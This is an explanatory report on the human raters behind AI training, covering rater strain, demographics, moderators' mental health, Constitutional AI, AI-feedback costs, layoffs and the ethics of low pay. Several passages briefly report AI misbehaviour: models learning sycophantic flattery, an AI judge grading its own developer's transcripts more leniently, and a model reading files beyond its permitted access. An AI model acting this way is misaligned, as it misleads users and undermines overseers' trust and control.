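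The shift would occur even if every rater worked alone. Shared conditions also make raters' judgments correlated, so each rater adds less new information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Training could enlarge the shift. In the Bradley–Terry formula, moving from 50% to 53% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.12. In an idealised version of RLHF, that difference multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds rise by about 13% when λ = 1 and more than triple when λ = 0.1.

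The 15 points and the 20% are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, but they have no direct evidence from preference ranking that strain shifts raters' choices. Most of the evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and it isn't known how many of those workers also compare answers. The direction of any shift is also uncertain, because exhausted raters might just as well lose patience with comforting replies and prefer short, practical ones.

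The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline crises, then measure features such as how soon it validates the user's feelings and how much advice it gives. Unusual warmth only on the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but a company might also have designed its chatbot that way. The planned pilot uses three versions of the open model Tulu 3 and can test whether the measurements work, but not whether rater strain affected the models.

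Records of individual raters would be much more informative, because they could show whether raters' preferences drift as they see more disturbing material, but vendors and developers keep these records private. Testing the reward model on held-back labels would not reveal this drift if the same strained raters supplied those labels.

### Raters' backgrounds

Differences between groups of raters are better documented than changes within one rater. For DICES, a dataset published in 2023, Aroyo and colleagues had many people judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. In one part, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of 990 conversations. In another, 123 Americans all rated the same 350, so differences between groups in that part can't come from the conversations.

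Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 safety ratings of conversations and found that ethnicity and gender together had strong effects on the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnicity responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to it. Some of these subgroups are small, so a few unusual raters could account for part of the differences between groups.

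PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records 1,500 people from 75 countries rating answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. But participants chose what to talk about, so some of the variation may reflect their topics instead of their standards.

Ratings also differ by raters' politics and gender. In a 2025 study of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, Ali and colleagues found that conservatives rated chatbot answers 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. When the researchers trained models on different groups' preferences, the models behaved differently. This is some of the most direct evidence that raters' identities can affect the finished model.

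Rater identity has the largest effect when a model is trained on only one group. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another prefer a certain answer. A reward model trained on equal numbers from both would learn a preference of 60%, and one trained on an 80–20 mix favoring the first group would learn 66%. Changing the mix would shift the learned preference by 6 points, much less than the 20 points that separate the groups.

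Evidence from commercial models suggests, but does not prove, that raters' identity changes the model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than its earlier models did. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were young and mostly graduates. However, OpenAI had selected those raters for agreeing with its own researchers, so the opinions may have come from the company as much as from the raters.

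The workforce has also changed since InstructGPT. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a report that GlobalLogic's team of AI raters for Google grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. Many of the first recruits were teachers. A result about InstructGPT's contractors may not hold for models these raters helped train.

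### Approval of flattering answers

Some biases don't depend on a rater's background. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth, and raters' preferences are one of its sources. Sharma and colleagues examined Anthropic's public comparisons from 2022 and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. The raters had held the conversations themselves, so the user's views were often their own.

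According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Shapira and colleagues worked out when training worsens a model's tendency to agree with users. Roughly, this happens if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than other answers the model might give. The bias in each label can be slight as long as it recurs across many conversations.

Recruiting a more varied group of raters wouldn't solve sycophancy if people of all backgrounds enjoy being agreed with. Having someone other than the user judge the answer may help more. Cox describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations and check, among other things, that the replies are not too sycophantic. These contractors have no personal stake in whether the chatbot praised a stranger's business plan. But telling raters to penalise flattery replaces their own preferences with the company's, which is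 only a problem if the company wanted to learn what the raters themselves prefer.

### What a rater's judgment is for

Whether a disagreement between raters is an error depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority. Each role implies a different choice of raters and a different treatment of disagreement. Raters who supply evidence can help to establish a fact or show what a community thinks.

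| Purpose | Whom to choose | How to check the work | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' answers | Treat it as error; the designers can overrule it |
| Establish a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | See whether raters converge | Usually look for one answer |
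| Learn a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't penalise departures from a reference answer | Record how opinion is divided |
| Give raters authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Don't penalise disagreement | Settle it by a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Suppose 100 raters judge a joke about an ethnic minority. Seventy find it acceptable and 30 find it offensive, including most of the raters who belong to that minority. A company that wants raters to apply its own judgment would check its policy and, if the policy allows the joke, mark the 30 as wrong. If the company wants to know whether the joke does harm, the 30 may be better judges than the 70, so it needs raters with varied experience more than a proportional sample. If it wants to know what the public thinks, the 70–30 split is the result. If the raters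 have the authority to decide, their vote settles the matter, but someone must first justify the voting rule and consider whether a minority deserves extra weight.

Golden questions suit the first two purposes, but for the other two they can do harm by removing people for sincerely holding unusual views. Majority voting also discards information when the aim is to learn how opinion is divided. Ali and colleagues found that training that preserved raters' disagreements reduced the model's toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes.

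Developers often mix these purposes without saying so. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement but also asked them about their own knowledge of sensitive speech, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters even though it wanted their independent judgment. Coyne considers both choices slightly self-defeating but accepts that Anthropic's may have been necessary in practice. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. A rater told only to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, public opinion or her own conscience, and different raters will guess differently.

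Coyne recommends different raters and procedures for different kinds of question. The company can reasonably decide whether its chatbot sounds cheerful. People with medical knowledge should judge a drug dose, and a representative group should say what counts as offensive. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should discuss a disputed election, Coyne favours giving the public real authority.

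This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgments. It is also hard to give raters authority in ordinary rating work, where the developer writes the instructions and the vendor can dismiss anyone who doesn't follow them. A developer that keeps those powers but presents the result as the public's choice shifts responsibility onto raters who never had control.

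## What does labelling disturbing material do to raters, and what reduces the harm?

People who review violent or sexual material for a living report high rates of depression and trauma symptoms, but it is harder to tell how much of this the work causes. Most of the evidence comes from social media moderators, who decide whether users' posts may stay online. Much less comes from AI safety labellers, who often read text instead of watching videos. Even less comes from adversarial testers, who must also imagine the harmful content they are trying to get a model to produce.

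### Surveys of social media moderators

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used questionnaires and clinical interviews. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material at work. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company.

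| Moderators | Instrument | Moderators' results | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166, international | Questionnaires (PDS-5 for post-traumatic stress disorder, or PTSD; PHQ-9 for depression) | 25.9% probable PTSD, 48.5% probable depression | None |
| 19, Seattle area | The same questionnaires | 26.3% and 42.1% | 15.4% and 30.8% |
| The same 19 | Clinical interviews | One with current PTSD (5.3%), three with a current mood disorder (15.8%) | None of the 26 had either |
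| 160, one company | Questionnaire (CORE-10, for general distress) | 24.4% moderate to severe distress | None |

A questionnaire score above the cutoff is a reason to see a clinician, not a diagnosis. Among the Seattle moderators, five scored above the cutoff on the PTSD questionnaire, while interviewers diagnosed one person with PTSD. If the questionnaire overcounted by the same factor among the international moderators, about 5% of them would have PTSD instead of 26%, but five people are too few to base a correction on.

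The interviewers also rated PTSD symptoms as more severe among the moderators, at about 5 points out of 80 compared with 0.04 in the comparison group. Much of that difference arises because they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and only one person in the comparison group had one. Repeated exposure to horrific material at work can count as a qualifying trauma.

The evidence on depression is somewhat better. Besides the three with a current mood disorder, 11 of the 19 moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the other 26. But nobody assessed these people before they took the job, so some may have been depressed already. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed significantly on any measure of depression.

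Spence and DeMarco's figure of 24.4% is lower than the 34.6% found in earlier research with an anonymous online sample. People harmed by the job probably had more reason to answer an open survey, whereas four in five moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied took part. In the same study, half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

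### The diagnoses in Kenya

In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators filed medical reports with a court in Nairobi. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reported that Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of them and classed 81% as having severe PTSD. The moderators had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023, and described seeing murders, suicides and child abuse every day.

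These figures don't measure how common PTSD is among moderators in general. The 144 were volunteers from a group of 185 people suing Meta and Sama. Moderators who felt harmed were more likely to sue, and a diagnosis could help their case. Many had also lost their jobs, which can itself cause distress, and Kanyanya had no comparison group.

None of this makes the diagnoses wrong. If 81% of the 144 had severe PTSD, that is about 117 people, equal to 45% of the 260 moderators whom Sama made redundant in Nairobi in 2023. The minimum share of all moderators with severe PTSD is lower than that, because others had worked there and left since 2019, but 117 severe cases is still a very large number for one workplace.

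### Safety labelling and adversarial testing

The evidence about how AI safety labelling affects raters is mostly testimony, such as the Sama workers' accounts of nightmares and broken relationships. Most people who scored toxic text for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* said at some point that the task was worse for their wellbeing than similar work, but the researchers did not diagnose anyone. Even mild text can upset people who read it all day. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, mention an earlier project in which labelling news articles reportedly gave people nightmares.

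Readers can easily overstate this evidence by combining it with the research on moderators. The two jobs are similar in many ways, but the rate of PTSD among people who watch videos of killings is not an estimate of the rate among people who read invented descriptions of them.

Adversarial testing might do a different kind of harm. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers may feel guilt or shame because they help create the material. For example, a tester might write like a white supremacist to see whether the model will produce racist propaganda. In earlier interviews, testers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress at having acted against their own values).

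Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and much of their case is by analogy. They cite research on American veterans, which found that those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than others with similar exposure to violence. A closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real. They also showed a weaker reaction when the character communicated only by text. But a brief stress response is very different from a lasting disorder. Anthropic measured its testers' wellbeing in 2022 and found that they felt positively about the task, so adversarial testing doesn't distress everyone.

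### Why the work may cause harm

Repeated exposure is the most obvious possible cause of harm. According to DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, work-related exposure to traumatic details can lead to PTSD, even through a screen. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link with hours of exposure per day, but most of their moderators spent about four hours or less on such content, perhaps because employers had set limits. Hardly any spent eight hours a day on it, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of that much exposure.

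Speed targets could make exposure more harmful by giving people no time to recover after seeing something upsetting. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision. Das and colleagues also cite moderators who found constant accuracy checks as stressful as a quota. Lack of control may add to the harm, since research on other occupations links depression to jobs that combine high demands with little say over the work. However, neither survey of moderators isolated the effect of targets.

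Secrecy agreements may cut people off from family and friends who could help. Among the international moderators, those who had discussed their job with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. This link was not significant in the smaller American sample, and it may also arise because people who feel ill or ashamed talk less.

Workers with insecure jobs may avoid asking for help if they fear that admitting distress will lose them the next contract. Moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service had much higher distress scores, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Contract workers may also have no health insurance to pay for care elsewhere.

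In Gauthier and colleagues' study, the strongest predictor of symptoms was how often people had thoughts such as "I am a failure". Such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression themselves, so this finding is weak evidence about what caused the symptoms.

### Consent and the right to refuse

Informed consent requires applicants to know what they will see before they accept the job. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama. He claims in legal filings that the company's adverts used titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing content, according to BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records.

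The vendor TaskUs uses a fuller procedure, which Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. It gives candidates a psychological test, explains the role in interviews and asks them to acknowledge what the work involves. The study didn't compare people hired this way with anyone else, so it can't show whether the procedure prevents illness. Even a candidate who agrees in good faith can't know how she will feel after six months of the work.

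That is a good reason to let workers refuse tasks later without penalty. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could do this. But a right to refuse does little to protect workers if refusals count against a quota, and a rater paid by the task loses money whenever she skips one. The evidence for this measure is indirect and comes mainly from research suggesting that control over a task makes it less stressful.

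### Limits on exposure

Employers can cap the hours raters spend on disturbing material or rotate them onto other work. This spreads the exposure over more people, so it reduces total harm only if heavy exposure is disproportionately harmful.

Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that it may be. People exposed daily had distress scores 4.5 points higher than those exposed weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those exposed less often. The two groups with less than daily exposure therefore had similar scores. If daily exposure caused the higher scores, moving people off the work for most of the week would help a great deal. However, the survey took place at one point in time and did not assign anyone to an exposure limit.

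### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Researchers have tested changes to the material more directly, with mixed results. Das and colleagues asked MTurk workers to classify nine images each, using one of six designs. A fixed blur reduced accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and a strong one reduced it by 27. A strong blur that workers could lift by moving the mouse over the image hardly affected accuracy. People who could adjust the blur with a slider reported a better mood than those who saw unblurred images. But the task took about 14 minutes, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of months of full-time work.

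Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied professional content moderators. After two weeks of reviewing unaltered images, 76 reviewers spent two weeks with greyscale ones and reported more positive feelings. Another 37 switched to blurred images and reported fewer positive feelings, apparently because the blur was frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings.

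Later experiments were less encouraging. When 309 people in a simulated moderation task saw blurred, greyscale or unaltered images at random, neither change reduced their anxiety, bad mood or intrusive memories. Another 365 people could choose the format. They picked blur 14% of the time and greyscale 16%, and these choices didn't help them either. People may have imagined the missing details. Meta told CNN that its moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white, but these results suggest that such tools are not enough to keep people safe.

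*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to AI text labelling. The study had 80 people moderate hateful comments, and for some participants it hid the target or rewrote offensive phrases in milder words. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group. The softened text didn't improve mood or reduce fatigue, though participants described the system in interviews as a helpful buffer. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also rated the softened comments as less hateful, which would be a problem if a developer wanted to know how severe the originals were.

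Showing moderators pleasant pictures seems no more reliable. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested pictures of baby animals and beautiful landscapes during moderators' breaks and found that they had little effect. It also found that people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative experiences. *AURA* (2024) lists other tools, including muting the sound and playing Tetris straight after viewing.

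### Counselling and later care

Surveys can underestimate the value of counselling, because people in distress are more likely to seek it. In Spence and DeMarco's study, participants who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was no lower. About 61% of participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

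TaskUs offers regular training in coping skills during paid hours. Savio and colleagues, who work for the company, followed 311 of its moderators for up to 16 months of employment. Average secondary trauma stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose slightly. The study had no control group, and only 131 people completed the third survey. At the second survey, those 131 had averaged 20.4 for secondary trauma, which means the other 180 had averaged about 22.3. The final average may look better partly because it leaves out people who were more distressed.

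Symptoms can outlast the job. BHRRC reported that, according to an affidavit by Kanyanya, many of the Kenyan moderators were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped. There is good evidence that therapies that help people challenge negative beliefs work for depression in general, so the harder problem is often who will pay for treatment. A Kenyan court ordered care for the Facebook moderators in 2023 (BHRRC, *Court orders companies incl. Meta to provide 'proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care'*, 2023). But in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation for affected workers (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

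A vendor may have closed by the time its former workers need help. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama has told creditors it is closing and selling its assets. Money for workers' care would be safer if it were set aside during the contract and protected from the vendor's creditors.

### Extra pay for explicit material

Extra pay may compensate people for a risk, but there is little sign that it reduces the risk. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 58% of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international ones earned $30,000 or less. Yet about 26% of each group scored above the PTSD cutoff. The groups differed in many other ways, and the Seattle group was tiny, so this is only weak evidence that pay makes no difference.

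In economic theory, unpleasant jobs pay more to attract the people who mind them least. This works only if workers understand the risk and can afford to say no. Sama's bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content added about 41% to a junior labeller's basic salary of $170. Someone supporting a family on the combined $240 would have a strong reason to keep working while unwell, for fear of losing the bonus. Sama also paid commission for speed, which rewarded people for reading more of the material.

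The bonus was also small compared with the possible harm. A labeller who stayed for five months would have received about $350 in total, which would cover little of the cost of treating an illness lasting years. Such a bonus would put less pressure on workers if the ordinary wage were enough to live on, and if anyone who asked to move to other work kept the bonus for a few months. It would then pay workers for past exposure instead of giving them a reason to accept more.

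## Can AI feedback replace human raters?

AI feedback, in which a model makes judgments in place of a human rater, can handle many routine comparisons for about a hundredth of what people cost. It can also reduce the number of people who have to read disturbing material, while blurring and counselling may make that material easier to bear. Developers still use crowdworkers, however, and are recruiting experts, partly to write the standards that AI judges apply.

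### How a model judges an answer

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described the method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then used a randomly chosen principle to criticise and rewrite its answer. After four rounds per prompt, the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

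In the second stage, the new model gave two answers to each prompt, and a separate judge model chose between them. The judge's input contained the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A language model assigns a probability to every next word, so the researchers could calculate the judge's preference from the probabilities of "A" and "B". If these were 0.6 and 0.2, the label would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75% in favour of A. The researchers then used the labels to train a reward model in the usual way.

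Larger judges did better when they reasoned in writing first, but their labels then became overconfident. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label trains the reward model to score the two answers 4.6 points apart. The researchers capped these labels at 60%, a gap of only 0.41 points, because the chatbot otherwise learned to give extreme answers. Too much training also made the chatbot tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the provocative prompts. AI feedback may therefore also be a source of the warmth that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect comes from strained raters.

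An AI judge can also score a single answer against a checklist. For a tax memo, a lawyer might allot four points for citing the right rule, three for stating the deadline and three for warning of a penalty. An answer that earns seven of the ten points gets a reward of 0.7, and developers can use that score to train the chatbot without a reward model.

### What Constitutional AI automated

| Task | Who did it |
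|---|---|
| Writing the principles | Researchers, who wrote 16 |
| Writing prompts that invite harmful answers | Crowdworkers wrote 42,496, and a model generated another 140,335 |
| Choosing the less harmful answer | A model, in 182,831 comparisons |
| Choosing the more helpful answer | Crowdworkers, in 135,296 comparisons |
| Comparing the finished chatbots | Crowdworkers, in about 18,400 comparisons |

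Anthropic's project removed only the human labels for harmlessness. It reused prompts that crowdworkers had written during earlier adversarial testing, so it still relied on some of their unpleasant work. The model that rewrote the answers had learned to be helpful from human comparisons, and so had the judge in the version where it wrote out its reasoning.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished chatbots found those trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the chatbots trained on human labels, because Bai and colleagues think their older instructions had led raters to reward evasive answers, while the new testers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal. This mismatch is also a good argument for AI feedback, since a developer who changes a principle can run the AI judge again, but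 one who changes the instructions for human raters has to buy new labels.

### How far developers rely on it now

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It had said the same of Claude Opus 5 in July. The company also trained these models on synthetic data generated by other models. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists synthetic text and the preference data used in reinforcement learning, but doesn't separate human preferences from AI ones.

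Anthropic still pays people to compare answers and test for harm nearly four years after it introduced Constitutional AI. It doesn't say in its accounts of training what proportion of the labels come from people.

### What each kind of label costs

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for adversarial testing in 2022. An AI comparison cost them one or two cents, including generating the conversation. This covers running the models but not any human feedback developers had paid for to train them.

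Difficult comparisons cost much more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. The cost of that time depends on who the rater is.

| Source of the label | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Crowdworker, 2022 | About $1.30 |
| Rater at $15 an hour, 419 seconds | $1.75 |
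| Professional at $100 an hour, 419 seconds | $11.64 |
| Lawyer at $400 an hour, 419 seconds | $46.56 |

In the same project, raters took only 9% longer when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, and these marks let the researchers derive about ten training pairs from each comparison instead of one.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether human or AI labels were better value. For helpfulness, $1,000 could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI ones. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, and the AI data did at least as well at every budget from $100 to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best AI-trained versions on helpfulness, but none did so on summarising text. A small amount of human data could also make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20%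 after $300 of human labels, and 53% after $15,600.

These results are probably biased somewhat towards AI feedback, because another AI model decided which answers were better, and its choices may resemble those of the model that labelled the training data. The human data also varied a lot in quality, so a developer with better raters might get better results from human feedback than these figures suggest.

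### Where AI judges agree with people

People disagree with one another, so a fair test of an AI judge is whether it agrees with them about as often as they agree among themselves. *Human or Synthetic?* compared its evaluation judge with two of its researchers on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. With so few comparisons, any of these figures could be off by about 12 points.

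An AI judge can also do well on some specialist work. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two people with relevant knowledge rated 30 pieces of feedback given to trainees. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other on whether the feedback was actionable was 0.76, and the AI's agreement with their average was 0.79. The AI's figure looks better partly because averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual error. The AI also produced the criteria, so the study didn't test whether it could work out what surgeons value.

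Some experts agree so little that the AI has hardly any standard to meet. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Their ratings of how well a response handled boundaries had a reliability of 0.087 out of 1, so a rating depended more on the expert than on the response. An AI judge could match one of these experts only by contradicting others, so somebody would still have to choose which expert's approach to write into the principles.

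AI judges are also weak at predicting what a particular person will prefer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A developer who wants to know how opinion is divided can't rely on predictions like these.

An AI judge's biases can spread further than a person's, because one model may supply every label. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Asking the same judge repeatedly won't remove a bias like that. The model that labelled the data for *Human or Synthetic?* voted 32 times on each pair, and about 92% of its helpfulness votes matched its majority verdict. As with human raters, that consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were sound.

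### The work left to people

People still decide what an AI judge should look for. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger group should redevelop them. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge extends its designers' judgment. It has no standing to represent the public, and using one shifts influence from a few dozen raters to whoever writes the principles. For professional work, those writers are increasingly experts. AI companies have paid experts billions of dollars in total for grading criteria, according to 凤凰网.

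Human judgment is also more useful on some comparisons than on others. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that when AI ratings clearly separated two responses, human raters also agreed with one another more. A developer could therefore use few raters on clear cases and more on ambiguous ones. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses limited human feedback on selected comparisons and leaves the rest to AI.

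Choosing carefully which comparisons humans label may be essential. When Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and AI data, training on the mixture generally worked less well than training on the better source alone. One model's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on a mixture, 59% after training on human data and 72% after training on AI data. But the researchers didn't reserve the human labels for difficult cases, so this is not much evidence against doing so.

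If people reviewed only the doubtful cases, nobody would notice when the AI judge was confidently wrong, so some of the apparently easy cases need a human check too. Anthropic's alignment tests of Mythos 5.1 combined tens of thousands of generated transcripts with expert review of hundreds. Even so, it was an outside partner that noticed Fable 5.1 reading files it should not have been able to reach.

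### Does automation solve the labour problem?

AI feedback can reduce people's exposure to disturbing material. In Constitutional AI, a model made 182,831 judgments that would otherwise have required people to read potentially harmful answers. But Kenyan workers had to read disturbing material before OpenAI's toxicity filter, also a form of automation, could learn to detect it.

AI feedback can reduce total exposure without reducing each worker's exposure. Suppose an AI filter handles 90% of passages and sends the rest to people. If the vendor keeps a tenth of its team, each remaining labeller reads as much as before, and more of it is borderline. If it keeps the whole team and gives them other work too, each person spends about 54 minutes of a nine-hour shift reading these passages. Keeping the whole team is probably much safer, but the vendor has to find the other work.

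Replacing human raters with AI also takes away their income. At $1.30 each, the 182,831 labels would have earned raters about $238,000. The number of jobs already lost to AI feedback is harder to establish, because recent layoffs may have had other causes.

In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. An internal email quoted in Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* said "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The company said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. This is good evidence of a shift towards experts, but the email didn't say that AI would do the generalists' work.

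More than 200 GlobalLogic contractors who rated Google's AI products lost their jobs in 2025. Business Standard reported that internal documents suggested the company was using raters' work to train a system that could replace them. But Tom's Hardware reported that it was unclear whether the system was ready to take over, and that many workers attributed the job losses to their complaints about pay. One rater who asked why was told only that the project was ramping down.

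In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had concentrated on data annotation after giving up content moderation, and the layoffs show how little security this milder work offered. However, a client's departure is not evidence of automation.

Demand for experts appears to be growing. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reported that platforms were recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. In late November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and sign up Chinese developers as customers. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes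 reporters doing such work, one of whom compared AI to a car and people to its fuel.

Few of these jobs will go to the people who lose the old ones, because the new jobs require different qualifications and most aren't open to applicants worldwide. Expert work isn't secure either. DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026), an automatically generated news brief and a weak source, reports that xAI temporarily stopped hiring specialist tutors in June 2026 because its recruiters couldn't keep up with the applications.

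Automation also comes too late for people harmed by earlier work. Tech-ish reported in April 2026 that a Kenyan court had again postponed its ruling in the case of 184 former Facebook moderators. Perrigo reported that their former employer, Sama, is now liquidating.

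## Is low pay wrong if workers accept it and gain from it?

Suppose a vendor offers a woman in Nairobi $1.50 an hour to label text. She knows what the job involves, and no other work available to her pays as much. If she takes it, she is better off, the vendor makes a profit and the developer gets its data. Many people would still call this exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Philosophers who defend such jobs ask how offering her the job can be worse than offering her nothing.

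Most of their arguments concern sweatshops, which are factories that supply multinational companies and have low pay and harsh conditions. The arguments give outsiders a good reason not to take such jobs away, but are much less successful at showing that the employer treats its workers fairly.

### The case for the low-paid job

*Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) defends sweatshop jobs on two grounds. A worker who takes such a job shows that she prefers it to her other options, so removing it will probably harm her. Her choice also deserves respect because it is her own decision about something central to her life, such as feeding a family or paying for a child's schooling.

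Poverty limits a worker's choices, but Zwolinski thinks this makes it worse to remove one of them. He imagines a kidnapper who asks his prisoner which of two meals she wants. She isn't free, but if he then gives her the one she didn't choose, he wrongs her a second time. Likewise, if a worker can choose only between theft, prostitution, hunger and a sweatshop, closing the sweatshop removes an option without freeing her from poverty.

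Zwolinski also cites evidence that sweatshops tend to pay more than other local jobs. In 1996, workers at Nike's plant in Serang, Indonesia, earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Few people criticise Nike for doing nothing for the poorer farm workers, or criticise a company that does all its work at home and so pays poor people abroad nothing. He finds it odd to blame only the company that helps poor workers a little.

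### The non-worseness claim

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the principle behind this puzzle its name, the non-worseness claim, though he did not accept it himself. It holds that an exchange between two parties can't be worse than no exchange at all under certain conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) lists:

- the stronger party has a right not to deal with the weaker one
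- both parties gain
- both consent
- nobody else suffers

A developer has no duty to hire annotators in Kenya. Some argue that if it may decline to hire a Kenyan worker, it can't be wrong to hire her at low pay that still leaves her better off.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't have to excuse low pay. Neglect may instead be worse than most of us think, and a company that could create jobs in Kenya but doesn't may deserve some blame too.

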